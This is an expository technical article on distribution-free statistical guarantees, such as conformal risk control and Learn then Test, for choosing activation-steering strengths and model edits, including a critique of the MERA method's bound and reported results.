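# Statistical guarantees for activation steering and model editing in language models

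## What a statistical guarantee about an intervention says

Activation steering and model editing change what a language model does without retraining it. The model passes a prompt through a stack of layers. Each layer uses a fixed set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to compute a long list of numbers, called activations, from the output of the layer below. Steering changes the activations while the model runs, whereas editing changes the weights, so the change stays in the model.

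Neither activation steering nor model editing works on every prompt, so anyone who wants to rely on one needs some idea of how often it will fail. The usual approach is to test the method on a sample of prompts and then bound the failure rate on prompts outside the sample.

Suppose a developer wants a chat model to refuse requests for help with weapons. She writes pairs of requests that differ in one respect ("how to build a bomb?" against "how to build a chair?"), records the activations at some middle layer for both, and averages the differences. The result is a vector $c$ that points, roughly, from harmless requests towards dangerous ones. While the model runs, she adds a multiple of this vector to the activations $e(x)$ that a prompt $x$ produces,

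$$e'(x) = e(x) + \lambda c,$$

and lets the rest of the computation carry on as before. The number $\lambda$ is the steering strength. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, gives the recipe in this form, with the same pair of requests, and warns that $\lambda$ needs careful tuning. If it is too small, some dangerous requests still get an answer. If it is too large, the model may refuse to talk about chairs, or stop producing sentences at all.

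A weight edit can do the same thing as steering. Many layers have a bias, a vector of parameters that the layer adds to its output on every prompt. If the developer adds $\lambda c$ to that bias and saves the model, it computes the same numbers as it did with steering, but she has now edited the weights. Most edits have a narrower aim, often to change a single fact. For example, the edited model should complete "The Space Needle is in" with a different city and otherwise change as little as possible. The distinction between steering and editing matters less for the statistics than one might expect, because both have settings (a strength, a layer, the size of the change), and a developer with one finished edit has one setting to test.

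### Success as a loss on the output

No one can put a probability on steering "working" before saying what counts as working. The standard device is a loss, a number from 0 to 1 that scores how badly the intervention went on one prompt. In the example, let $L(\lambda; x)$ be 1 if the model steered at strength $\lambda$ gives the dangerous instructions and 0 if it refuses. The average of the loss over the prompts that the model will meet is the risk,

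$$R(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\,[L(\lambda; X)],$$

and for a loss that takes only the values 0 and 1 the risk is just the failure rate. All the guarantees below bound either $R$ or something very close to it.

This loss scores the text. A vector can move the activations as the developer intended and still leave the reply unchanged, so a bound on the activations doesn't guarantee the same thing as a bound on the text. Language models also usually sample their replies at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and instructions the next. The risk then averages over this sampling too, and the bound covers only one reply per prompt, although a user can send the same prompt many times.

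A second language model often scores free text, a practice whose reliability Dobriban questions, and the bound then applies only to that model's scores. A low failure rate after steering is also little evidence that steering helped if the unsteered model already refused nearly everything. To measure what steering added, a developer has to build a comparison with the unsteered model into the loss.

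Measuring side effects requires a separate loss, because a model that refuses every request could still satisfy a guarantee on the first loss alone. In the refusal example, this second loss could be 1 when the steered model refuses a harmless request that the unsteered model answered, and 0 otherwise. For an edited fact, it could be 1 when a neighbouring fact has also changed. The second loss is usually measured on different prompts from the first, such as harmless requests instead of harmful ones, and it tends to move in the opposite direction as the intervention gets stronger.

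### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed conformal prediction in the late 1990s. The commonly used version, split conformal prediction, uses one set of data to build a method and a separate set to calibrate it. In the refusal example, it works as follows.

1. The developer builds the steering vector on other data and then leaves it alone. Only the strength is still open.
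2. She collects $n$ calibration prompts, here dangerous requests, and finds for each the smallest strength $s_i$ at which the model refuses. This number is the prompt's score.
3. She chooses a tolerable failure rate $\alpha$, sorts the scores so that $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$, and computes $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. She deploys the strength $\hat\lambda = s_{(k)}$.

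The guarantee for the next prompt, number $n+1$, is

$$\mathbb{P}\,(s_{n+1} > \hat\lambda) \le \alpha.$$

The chance that the new prompt needs more strength than the developer supplies is at most $\alpha$. The construction assumes that if the model refuses a prompt at one strength, it also refuses it at every greater strength. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes the construction for 0/1 losses in general.

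With 500 prompts and $\alpha = 5\%$, the rule sets the threshold at the 476th smallest score. With 19 prompts, the threshold is the largest score. With 18, it would be the 19th smallest score, which does not exist. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) handle this case in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* by appending an infinite score to the list, which makes the threshold infinite. For steering, that means no finite strength carries the guarantee, so the developer has to abstain and leave the model unsteered.

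The proof rests on exchangeability. Random quantities are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single source have this property. So do prompts that someone draws without replacement from a fixed pool, though these are not independent. (A shift in the kind of prompt between calibration and deployment destroys it.)

Now put the $n$ calibration scores and the new score in one list and assume no ties. Under exchangeability the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. It exceeds the $k$-th smallest calibration score only if its rank in the full list is $k+1$ or higher, and there are $n+1-k$ such ranks, so

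$$\mathbb{P}\,(s_{n+1} > s_{(k)}) = \frac{n+1-k}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

because $k$ is at least $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$. That is the whole argument. It also shows that the rule wastes little: as Lindemann and colleagues note, for scores with a continuous distribution the success probability exceeds $1-\alpha$ by at most $1/(n+1)$.

The argument assumes nothing about the model, the layer or the quality of the vector. With a useless vector the guarantee still holds, but $\hat\lambda$ rises, perhaps until the procedure abstains, and the side effects get worse. The developer can build the vector from prompts very different from those in deployment, since only the calibration prompts have to match. But the guarantee no longer holds if she adjusts the vector after looking at the calibration scores, because those scores are then no longer exchangeable with the score of a new prompt.

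The probability in the guarantee is taken over both the calibration prompts and the new prompt. If many developers each collected 500 prompts, set a threshold and then received one new request, the intervention would fail on at most 5% of those requests. A single developer uses one calibration set for many requests, and her failure rate can be higher than 5%.

If the prompts are independent and the scores are continuous, her long-run failure rate is above 5% exactly when the 476th score falls below the true 95th percentile. This happens when at most 24 of her 500 scores lie above that percentile. On average 25 do, and the binomial distribution gives about a 47% chance of 24 or fewer. So nearly half of developers who follow the rule correctly end up with a strength that fails more than 5% of the time, though usually only slightly more.

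*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (Clarke and Stellato, 2026) draws the same distinction for a rule that stops an optimisation program early. It shows that, with high probability, the rule's success probability for a fixed calibration set stays above $1-\alpha$ minus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of calibration cases.

### Bounding the average loss

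Split conformal prediction deals with yes-or-no failures. Often a graded loss is more natural, such as the share of an answer that is still wrong after an edit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to such losses. Write $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ for the average loss on the $n$ calibration prompts at setting $\lambda$. For losses between 0 and 1 the rule is

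$$\hat\lambda = \inf\left\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\},$$

the smallest setting at which the calibration average, after adding one imaginary prompt with the worst possible loss, is still no more than $\alpha$. The guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)] \le \alpha.$$

The expectation is again taken jointly over the calibration prompts and the new prompt (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). With a 0/1 loss, the rule gives the same threshold as split conformal prediction. With 500 calibration prompts and $\alpha = 5\%$, it accepts a setting with up to 24 failures, since $(24+1)/501$ is just under 5%.

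The proof shows what the extra $1/(n+1)$ is for, and also where the method's main condition comes in. Suppose the developer could see all $n+1$ losses, including the one still to come, and chose the smallest setting $\lambda'$ at which their average is at most $\alpha$. By exchangeability the new prompt is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss at $\lambda'$ is that average, and the bound holds. She cannot see the last loss, so she assumes the worst and ends up at a setting $\hat\lambda$ no smaller than $\lambda'$. If the loss can only fall as the setting grows, her loss at $\hat\lambda$ is no larger than at $\lambda'$, and the bound survives. (The theorem also assumes that the largest available setting brings every loss down to $\alpha$ or below.)

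So the basic form needs a monotone loss, meaning one that never rises on any prompt as $\lambda$ increases. This is a serious restriction for steering, because a stronger push may turn instructions into a refusal and a still stronger one may turn the refusal into gibberish. A loss that counts both the instructions and the gibberish as failures then falls and rises again. Without monotonicity, the smallest strength that looks good on the calibration prompts may look good only by luck. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for any $\alpha$, there are losses that bring the rule's expected loss arbitrarily close to the worst possible value.

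Their repair is to replace each prompt's loss at $\lambda$ by its largest value at $\lambda$ or any higher setting,

$$\tilde L_i(\lambda) = \sup_{\lambda' \ge \lambda} L_i(\lambda'),$$

and to apply the same rule to these inflated losses. The guarantee comes back in full, but for steering the price can be absurd. If the highest strength on offer produces gibberish on every prompt, the inflated loss is 1 at every strength and nothing passes. A developer who takes this route has to cap the range of strengths beforehand.

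Another option is to smooth out the bumps in the average loss and leave the individual losses unchanged. This is a milder adjustment, but *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), which compares the two approaches, points out that this method's guarantee is only asymptotic. It holds in the limit of infinite calibration data, so it doesn't cover a calibration set of 500 prompts.

A newer approach does not require monotonicity. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) observes that monotonicity matters only because it makes the selection rule stable, meaning that adding or removing one prompt does not make the loss worse. If a rule is stable up to an error $\beta$, a developer who wants risk $\alpha$ can keep the guarantee by aiming for the stricter target $\alpha - \beta$.

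The size of $\beta$ depends on the loss. For arbitrary losses between 0 and 1 on a grid of settings, with independent prompts and one setting known to have zero loss, the paper's bound on $\beta$ shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt n$. With 500 prompts and 11 candidate strengths, that formula gives a $\beta$ of about 9 percentage points, which is more than most users would accept on a 5% target. Losses that change smoothly with the setting, unlike a refusal loss that jumps from 1 to 0, have a much smaller $\beta$, of order $1/n$, provided the average loss crosses $\alpha$ cleanly.

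### Bounds that hold with high probability

A guarantee on average risk does not ensure that each user's risk stays below the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied conformal risk control to a program that marks polyps in medical images, with $\alpha = 10\%$ and 1,000 calibration images, and repeated the experiment over 1,000 random splits of the data. The mean risk was 9.87%, within the guarantee. The standard deviation across splits was 1.14 points, so many individual splits had a measured risk above 10%, although some of that spread comes from measuring each risk on only 781 test images.

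A developer who wants assurance about her own calibration set needs a two-part statement, with a risk level $\alpha$ and a separate error probability $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{P}\,\big(R(\hat\lambda) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here the probability is over the draw of the calibration set alone, since $R$ is already an average over future prompts. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the guarantee means that at most one calibration set in twenty leads to a setting whose long-run failure rate is above 5%.

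Bates and colleagues obtain this for what they call risk-controlling prediction sets. They designed the method for classifiers that return a set of labels, but the reasoning carries over to any setting with a monotone risk. It starts from an upper confidence bound $\hat R^+(\lambda)$, a number computed from the calibration losses that lies at or above the true risk with probability at least $1-\delta$ at each single $\lambda$. The rule is

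$$\hat\lambda = \inf\{\lambda : \hat R^+(\lambda') < \alpha \text{ for all } \lambda' \ge \lambda\}.$$

The developer starts at the strongest setting and moves down for as long as the upper bound stays below $\alpha$. She needs no correction for checking many settings if the true risk changes continuously and never rises as the setting gets stronger. Let $\lambda^*$ be the setting where the true risk equals $\alpha$. The risk at her chosen setting can exceed $\alpha$ only if she stops below $\lambda^*$, which requires an upper bound under $\alpha$ at $\lambda^*$ itself. This happens with probability at most $\delta$. The proof assumes independent draws from one distribution, which is slightly stronger than exchangeability.

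### Twenty-five failures in five hundred

What remains is to compute the upper bound. Take one fixed steering strength, 500 calibration prompts and 25 failures, an observed rate of 5%. The simplest tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which works for independent losses between 0 and 1:

$$\hat R^+ = \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}} = 0.05 + \sqrt{\frac{\log 20}{1000}} \approx 0.105.$$

With 95% confidence, the true failure rate is at most about 10.5%, roughly double the observed rate. The formula adds the same 5.5 points whatever the losses are, so even zero failures on 500 prompts would not certify a failure rate of 5% or less.

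For a 0/1 loss this is needlessly crude. The number of failures then follows a binomial distribution exactly, and one can ask directly which failure rates are compatible with so few of them. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is the largest rate $r$ for which 25 or fewer failures would still have probability at least $\delta$:

$$\hat R^+ = \sup\{r : \mathbb{P}(\mathrm{Binomial}(500, r) \le 25) \ge 0.05\} \approx 0.07.$$

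Bates and colleagues recommend always using the exact binomial bound for binary losses. For graded losses, they offer the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which combines a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality with a binomial tail. They also offer a bound due to Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which is tighter when the losses vary little and was the best all-round choice in their comparisons.

| Method | Figure for 25 failures in 500 | Meaning of the figure |
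|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 5.2% | Expected loss, averaged over calibration sets and new prompts |
| Simple Hoeffding | 10.5% | Failure rate at this strength, 95% confidence over the calibration draw |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 7.5% | As for Hoeffding |
| Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) | about 7% | As for Hoeffding, for 0/1 losses only |

The 5.2% in the top row is the lowest target $\alpha$ at which conformal risk control would have accepted this strength, and the developer has to fix that target before she sees the data. The figure is smaller than the others because conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee, so it doesn't show that the method is sharper. For the same reason, when the target is fixed at 5%, conformal risk control allows 24 failures in 500, while the exact binomial bound at 95% confidence allows only 16.

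### Testing several settings

The calculation above was for a strength that the developer had fixed in advance. If she tries ten and reports the best, she has given luck ten chances, and without monotonicity the argument that made the search free no longer applies. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the search as a problem of multiple hypothesis testing. For each candidate $\lambda_j$ out of $N$, the null hypothesis is that the setting is bad, $R(\lambda_j) > \alpha$. The calibration data yield a p-value, which for a 0/1 loss is

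$$p_j = \mathbb{P}\,\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(n, \alpha) \le n\hat R(\lambda_j)\big),$$

the probability of so few failures if the true rate were only just too high. The simplest correction for multiple tests, Bonferroni's, approves the settings

$$\hat\Lambda = \{\lambda_j : p_j \le \delta/N\},$$

and the guarantee is

$$\mathbb{P}\,\big(R(\lambda) \le \alpha \text{ for every } \lambda \in \hat\Lambda\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

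As before, the probability is over the random draw of calibration data, and the method assumes that prompts are drawn independently from one distribution. The loss does not have to be monotone. If no setting passes, the method returns nothing, and the model stays unsteered.

Because the guarantee covers all approved settings at once, the developer can choose among them in any way she likes, including by looking at the same data again. For example, she could choose the approved strength whose replies read best.

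The correction loosens the bound only slightly when there are few candidates. With ten strengths, each has to pass at $\delta/10 = 0.5\%$, and the exact upper bound for 25 failures in 500 rises from about 7% to about 8%. The effect is larger with very many candidates. *IntroConformal* (2026), which removes doubtful claims from the output of models that describe images, has 400 calibration prompts and up to 20,000 candidate thresholds. A nominal risk level of 10% at $\delta = 10\%$ becomes 17% once the bound has to hold for all the thresholds together. The paper's name for its procedure, conformal risk control, can mislead because the guarantee is of the high-probability kind.

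Fixed sequence testing needs no correction. The developer chooses an order of settings before she sees the calibration data, tests each at the full level $\delta$, and stops at the first that fails. She can approve a bad setting only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which has probability at most $\delta$ however many settings follow. The guarantee holds for any order chosen this way, but she may approve few settings if one that is likely to fail comes early.

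*Learn then Test* also deals with side effects. Suppose the developer wants the failure rate on dangerous requests below $\alpha_1$ and the rate of needless refusals below $\alpha_2$. She computes a p-value for each risk at each strength and keeps the larger of the two,

$$p_j = \max(p_{j,1},\, p_{j,2}),$$

and then proceeds as before. If a strength is bad, at least one of its risks is too high, and the p-value for that risk alone is enough to make a wrong approval unlikely. Nothing here requires the two losses to move in the same direction, which makes the method a better fit for steering than the monotone rules. In an image-classification experiment with two risks and $\delta = 10\%$, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that one version of the procedure broke its limits in 10% of random splits, which is to say exactly as often as it was allowed to.

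*CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries written by a language model, uses both kinds of rule. It controls invented content with a single threshold, and conformal risk control suffices because the loss never rises as the threshold increases. Omissions depend on a pair of parameters with no natural "smallest setting", so *CARE* controls them using Learn then Test with a fixed sequence.

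### Questions to ask of any guarantee

Take the claim that a steering vector "works 95% of the time, guaranteed".

The bound may limit a distance between activations, the output of a probe (a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations), a judge's verdict on the text, or a person's judgement. Only the last two concern what a user sees, and none of the four covers side effects unless the guarantee includes a second loss for them.

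The rules in this section give marginal guarantees, which hold on average over prompts like those in the calibration set. If one request in twenty is in Welsh, a steering vector that fails on every Welsh request and no others still meets a 5% limit on the failure rate. A conditional guarantee, which holds within each language or for each prompt, is stronger, and the developer has to ask for it separately.

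The 95% may be an average over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn, or a bound for the one set the developer collected, with its own failure probability $\delta$. In the second case, the reader also needs to know how many strengths, layers and vectors the developer tried on those prompts before choosing the reported intervention.

Every such guarantee requires independent or exchangeable data, and some also require a monotone loss or a setting known to be safe. A developer can check on her calibration prompts whether the loss is monotone, but she cannot use those prompts to check whether future ones will resemble them.

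## Choosing a steering strength by testing on held-out prompts

People who steer a model usually choose the strength by trying several values and keeping the one that looks best. *To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou et al., 2025) turns this search into a statistical test. Its method, MERA (mechanistic error reduction with abstention), steers a model away from wrong answers on tasks where the correct answer is known. It leaves the model unsteered unless the improvement on held-out prompts is too large to attribute to chance. This is essentially Learn then Test applied to the gain from steering.

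### From a predicted error to a shift in the activations

MERA adjusts the steering strength according to the model's current error, as estimated by a linear probe. To train the probes, Hedström and colleagues run about 3,000 prompts through the model and record the activations $h$ and the model's error, defined as one minus the probability it gives to the correct label. For each layer, they then fit weights $w$ so that $w^\top h$ approximates the error.

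While the model runs, MERA looks for the smallest shift $v$ that brings the predicted error down to a threshold $\tau$. (The paper writes $\alpha$ for this threshold, which here already stands for a tolerated risk.)

$$\min_v \|v\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w^\top(h+v) \le \tau.$$

If the prediction is already at or below $\tau$, the smallest shift is zero. Otherwise the shift has to satisfy $w^\top v = \tau - w^\top h$. Any part of $v$ at right angles to $w$ would make the shift longer without changing $w^\top v$, so the best shift lies along $w$:

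$$v^\star = \frac{\tau - w^\top h}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

With $\tau = 0.4$, an activation with a predicted error of 0.7 gets three times the shift of one with a predicted error of 0.5, and an activation at 0.3 gets none. The paper also writes the strength as $\max(0, (\tau - w^\top h)/\|w\|^2)$, but this reverses the sign, so the strength is zero exactly when a shift is needed. The formula above is the correct solution.

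The shift always brings the probe's prediction down to $\tau$ at that layer, but the answer can still be wrong because the probe may predict errors badly. Hedström and colleagues also train the probe on activations from only the token where the answer appears, then apply the shifts at every token and every layer because that gave the best results in their comparisons. We can only find out whether a given $\tau$ helps by testing the model's actual answers.

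### The test that a threshold has to pass

Hedström and colleagues try $K = 10$ thresholds between 0 and 1 on $N$ calibration prompts that played no part in training the probes. Let $\hat\Delta(\tau)$ be the change in accuracy on these prompts when MERA steers with threshold $\tau$. A threshold passes if

$$\hat\Delta(\tau) > \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the smallest gain worth having, set to zero in the experiments, and $\delta$ is the tolerated probability of a wrong approval, set to 1%. MERA uses the passing threshold with the largest gain, or abstains if none passes.

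The square root comes from two steps. First take one threshold, fixed in advance, with true gain $\Delta(\tau)$ over all prompts of this kind. For $N$ independent measurements between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{P}\big(|\hat\Delta(\tau) - \Delta(\tau)| > b\big) \le 2e^{-2Nb^2}.$$

Giving each of the $K$ thresholds an equal share of the error probability means setting $2e^{-2Nb^2} = \delta/K$, and solving for $b$ gives the square root above. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ all $K$ measured gains lie within $b$ of the true ones. In that case every threshold with a measured gain above $\varepsilon + b$ has a true gain above $\varepsilon$. This includes the one with the largest measured gain, so MERA can test all $K$ thresholds and choose that one.

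With 250 calibration prompts, the required gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2000}{500}} \approx 0.123,$$

or 12.3 percentage points. Steering has to correct at least 31 more answers than it breaks. With 210 prompts the bar is 13.5 points.

Adding candidates raises the threshold only slowly, because $K$ appears inside a logarithm. If a developer also searched over layers and token positions, for a total of 1,000 combinations, the threshold would be 15.6 points. The number of prompts matters much more, and halving the threshold takes four times as many prompts.

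When the correction for $K$ is too strict, Hedström and colleagues suggest choosing the best threshold on one part of the calibration data and testing only that one on the rest. An even split does worse here because the second half has only 125 prompts, which puts the bar for a single candidate at 14.6 points. The even split is better only when $K$ exceeds $2/\delta$, which is 200 candidates at $\delta = 1\%$.

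The probability $\delta$ limits the share of calibrations that end in a wrong approval, not the share of approvals that are wrong. If a developer ran the procedure with $\delta = 0.01$ on 100 tasks where steering never helps, she should expect at most one approval on average, but any approval she got would be wrong.

Some methods described as calibration don't include a test of this kind. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, Becker, Chu and Lao (2026) draw candidate strengths from a bell curve whose centre and width depend on how similar the prompt's concept is to the steering vector. They call this "probabilistic strength calibration". The method randomizes the choice of strength, but no step bounds how often the steered model will fail on new prompts.

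### The range of a paired difference

MERA's proof has two gaps that the paper doesn't discuss. The calculations below are not in the paper, but they use only its formula and settings.

The first gap is that the appendix assumes a performance measure between 0 and 1, which is true of accuracy but not of a change in accuracy. On a single prompt, steering can correct a wrong answer ($+1$), break a right one ($-1$) or make no difference ($0$). This range is twice as wide, and the margin in Hoeffding's inequality is proportional to the width, so the margin doubles to 24.7 points for 250 prompts and 26.9 points for 210.

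With the correct range, a margin of 12.3 points gives no guarantee. The inequality shows only that each useless threshold has at most a 15% chance of passing, and across ten thresholds these bounds add up to more than 100%. The actual chance is much smaller when steering leaves most answers unchanged, but the published argument does not show this.

Hoeffding's inequality is a poor tool for this job anyway, because it ignores how few answers change. An exact test does better. Suppose steering corrects $n_+$ answers and breaks $n_-$. If it has no true benefit, a changed answer is at most as likely to be a correction as a breakage, so the corrections are no more numerous than heads in $n_+ + n_-$ tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is

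$$p = \mathbb{P}\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(n_+ + n_-,\, \tfrac12) \ge n_+\big),$$

and with ten candidates and $\delta = 1\%$ a threshold passes if $p \le 0.001$. Ten corrections and no breakages are enough, since $2^{-10} \approx 0.00098$.

| Test, with $K=10$, $\delta=1\%$, $N=250$ | Net corrections needed | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula | 31 | 12.3 |
| Hoeffding with the correct range | 62 | 24.7 |
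| Exact test, no answers broken | 10 | 4.0 |
| Exact test, 4 answers broken | 16 | 6.4 |

The exact test shows only that the gain is above zero, which is all that MERA's experiments required with $\varepsilon = 0$. Hedström and colleagues say that any valid bound can replace theirs, so this correction requires no other change to the method. It would also let MERA accept many modest improvements that the published formula rules out.

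The second gap is in the statement of the guarantee. The paper's Equation 9 reads, in the notation used here,

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\hat\Delta(\tau^\star) > \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\tau^\star$ is the selected threshold. But $\hat\Delta$ is the gain on the calibration prompts, which the developer can simply look up, and a selected threshold exceeds $\varepsilon$ there by construction. A useful guarantee has to concern the true gain $\Delta(\tau^\star)$, and the appendix does argue about that quantity. It also has to allow for abstention. The statement that the argument supports, once the range is right, is that the probability of selecting a threshold whose true gain is $\varepsilon$ or less is at most $\delta$.

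### Results on five classification tasks

Hedström and colleagues tested MERA on six small models, the base and instruction-tuned (IT) versions of Llama with 1 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion. The five tasks were answering yes-or-no questions about financial headlines, labeling text messages as spam or "ham", judging the sentiment of financial text, answering high-school-level multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark, and answering professional-level ones. The calibration and test sets had 250 prompts each, or 210 for MMLU.

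The "last" mode reads the answer by comparing the probabilities of the valid labels right after the prompt. The "exact" mode takes the first valid label in the text the model writes. The table gives the unsteered accuracy in the "last" mode, in percent, followed by the change with MERA in percentage points.

| Task | Llama | Llama IT | Gemma | Gemma IT | Qwen | Qwen IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
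| Yes/No | 34, +35 | 44, +25 | 45, +23 | 64, +5 | 36, +30 | 33, +36 |
| SMS Spam | 13, +76 | 89, 0 | 11, +6* | 22, 0 | 36, +53 | 11, +78 |
| Sentiment | 6, 0 | 24, 0 | 12, +43 | 90, +2 | 36, 0 | 7, +65 |
| MMLU high school | 19, 0 | 20, +26 | 15, 0 | 17, +3* | 27, −1* | 32, 0 |
| MMLU professional | 27, 0 | 44, 0 | 26, 0 | 44, 0 | 33, 0 | 20, +8 |

The asterisks mark three cells that conflict with the paper's main results table, which shows no change in any of them. That table reports relative gains, meaning the share of errors that steering removed or, where accuracy fell, the share of correct answers lost.

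Of the 60 results for MERA in the main table, across both reading modes, 24 are positive, 34 are zero and two are slightly negative. Most of the zeros are presumably abstentions. Zeros are especially common on MMLU, where only three of the 24 results are positive. Hedström and colleagues suggest that some datasets are harder to steer because of their difficulty or number of labels, and that a linear probe may miss what goes wrong on them.

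Some of the largest gains may come from models giving the same label to every input. On SMS Spam, the three models that improved most in the "last" mode all ended at 88% or 89%. Four of the six models started at exactly 10.8% in at least one mode, while Llama IT started at 89.2% in the "last" mode. These two figures add up to 100%, as they would if each model gave every message the same label and the models differed only in which label they gave. On Yes/No, where 67.5% of the correct answers are "No", all six models ended between 65% and 70% in the "last" mode.

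On these two tasks, then, MERA may mostly have switched the models from one habitual answer to the other. This is an inference, because the paper does not report accuracy by label. Accuracy improved either way, but a developer who wanted a spam filter would learn little from the improvement. A switch in habitual answers cannot explain some other results. Qwen IT reached 72% on Sentiment, where always giving the most common label would score 55%, and Llama IT reached 46% on high-school MMLU, where doing so would score 31%.

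Some of the smaller gains are hard to reconcile with the published bar. A threshold must gain 12.3 or 13.5 points on the calibration set to pass, yet eight of the 24 positive results are gains of 2 to 11 points on the test set. Test gains can be lower than calibration gains by chance, and choosing the best of ten thresholds makes this more likely. But Gemma IT starts at 90.0% on the Sentiment test set in one mode and 88.4% in the other, so it could gain at most 10.0 or 11.6 points. To pass, it would have had to start lower on the calibration set, answer nearly everything there correctly after steering, and then gain only 2 points on the test set. It seems more likely that the experiments used a lower bar than the formula gives. With the corrected range, only about half of the positive test gains are above the bar.

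The declines are small. In the main table, Qwen IT loses 1% of its correct answers on high-school MMLU in both modes. That is one answer out of 210, and it disappears when the raw change is rounded to whole points. The table of raw changes has three declines, of 1, 2 and 4 points, all in cells where the main table shows zero. A guarantee about the true gain is compatible with a small loss on 250 test prompts. But a threshold that had just gained 12 points on similar prompts should seldom produce a loss, so the support for the claim that MERA never makes the model worse is weaker than the formula suggests.

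Abstention clearly helps when the steering vector is bad. Hedström and colleagues also tried vectors from probes that classify answers as right or wrong, at a fixed strength and with no test. Accuracy fell to zero in six of 60 results. When they used the same probes inside MERA, 54 of 60 results showed no change, six improved and none got worse. However, on Sentiment, this kind of vector removed 87% of Llama IT's errors at the fixed strength and 21% with MERA. MERA can choose only from the settings it tests, and the fixed strength was not one of them.

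### Why a stronger push can work worse

Basic conformal risk control chooses the smallest setting that looks safe and assumes that every stronger setting is at least as safe. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains theoretically why steering does not satisfy this assumption. It studies a simplified language model in which each concept has its own set of words and the model has perfectly learned the probabilities in its training data. The steering vector is the average activation for contexts with the target concept minus the average for contexts without it.

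In this model, steering at strength $\lambda$ reweights the probability of each next word $z$ after a context $c$:

$$p_\lambda(z \mid c) \propto p(z \mid c)\, e^{\lambda M(z)}.$$

The number $M(z)$ is the average log-probability of $z$ over the contexts with the concept, minus its average over the contexts without it. Words that belong to the concept have a high $M$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log p_\lambda(z \mid c) = M(z) - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[M],$$

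where the last term is the average of $M$ under the steered probabilities. As $\lambda$ grows, probability moves towards words with high $M$, so this average keeps rising. A word therefore becomes more likely until the average overtakes its own $M$, and less likely after that. Only the words with the very highest $M$ gain without end.

When a developer steers a model towards joy with moderate strength, many joyful words become more likely. At an extreme strength, the probability concentrates on one or two of them, whatever the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a matching result for real transformer models, whose next-word probabilities stop depending on the prompt as the strength goes to infinity.

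They also derive the cost. For small strengths, the model's cross-entropy (its average surprise at ordinary text, where lower is better) rises by

$$\tfrac12\,\overline{\mathrm{Var}}(M)\,\lambda^2,$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{Var}}(M)$ is the variance of $M$ over the next word, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to $\lambda$, because the trained model already sits at the minimum of the cross-entropy. Doubling a small strength thus quadruples the damage, whereas the concept's probability begins to rise straight away. The formula holds only near zero, and at large strengths the damage levels off.

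Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts, including "evil", "joy" and "depression". The probabilities of individual words rose and fell as predicted, and the cross-entropy was U-shaped around zero steering strength. The theory also predicts that the total probability of the target concept never falls as the strength grows. This mostly held in the generated text, as scored by another language model. At some strengths, punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the text degenerated.

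Basic conformal risk control therefore cannot be used with any loss that counts both missing effects and damaged text. It also requires a safe setting at one end of the range of strengths, and neither end is safe for such a loss.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* shows what it costs to use the same rule without monotonicity. For $m$ candidate settings and $n$ independent calibration prompts, with losses between 0 and 1 and a last setting whose risk meets the target, the expected loss can exceed the target by at most

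$$D = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m)}{2n}} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2m)}}.$$

With ten strengths and 500 prompts, $D$ is 6.4 percentage points. A developer who wants 5% would then have an adjusted target below zero, and she needs more than 800 prompts to make it positive. The paper also proves that an excess of this order is unavoidable for this selection rule in the worst case.

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows the same kind of failure in a related problem, deciding which questions a model should answer. The goal is to keep the error rate among the answered questions below a limit. This rate can rise or fall as the model answers more questions. An earlier method chose the most permissive confidence threshold that met the limit on the calibration data. Wang and colleagues constructed a case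 with 25 calibration examples and a limit of 20% where this method has an error rate of 20.8%, calculated exactly.

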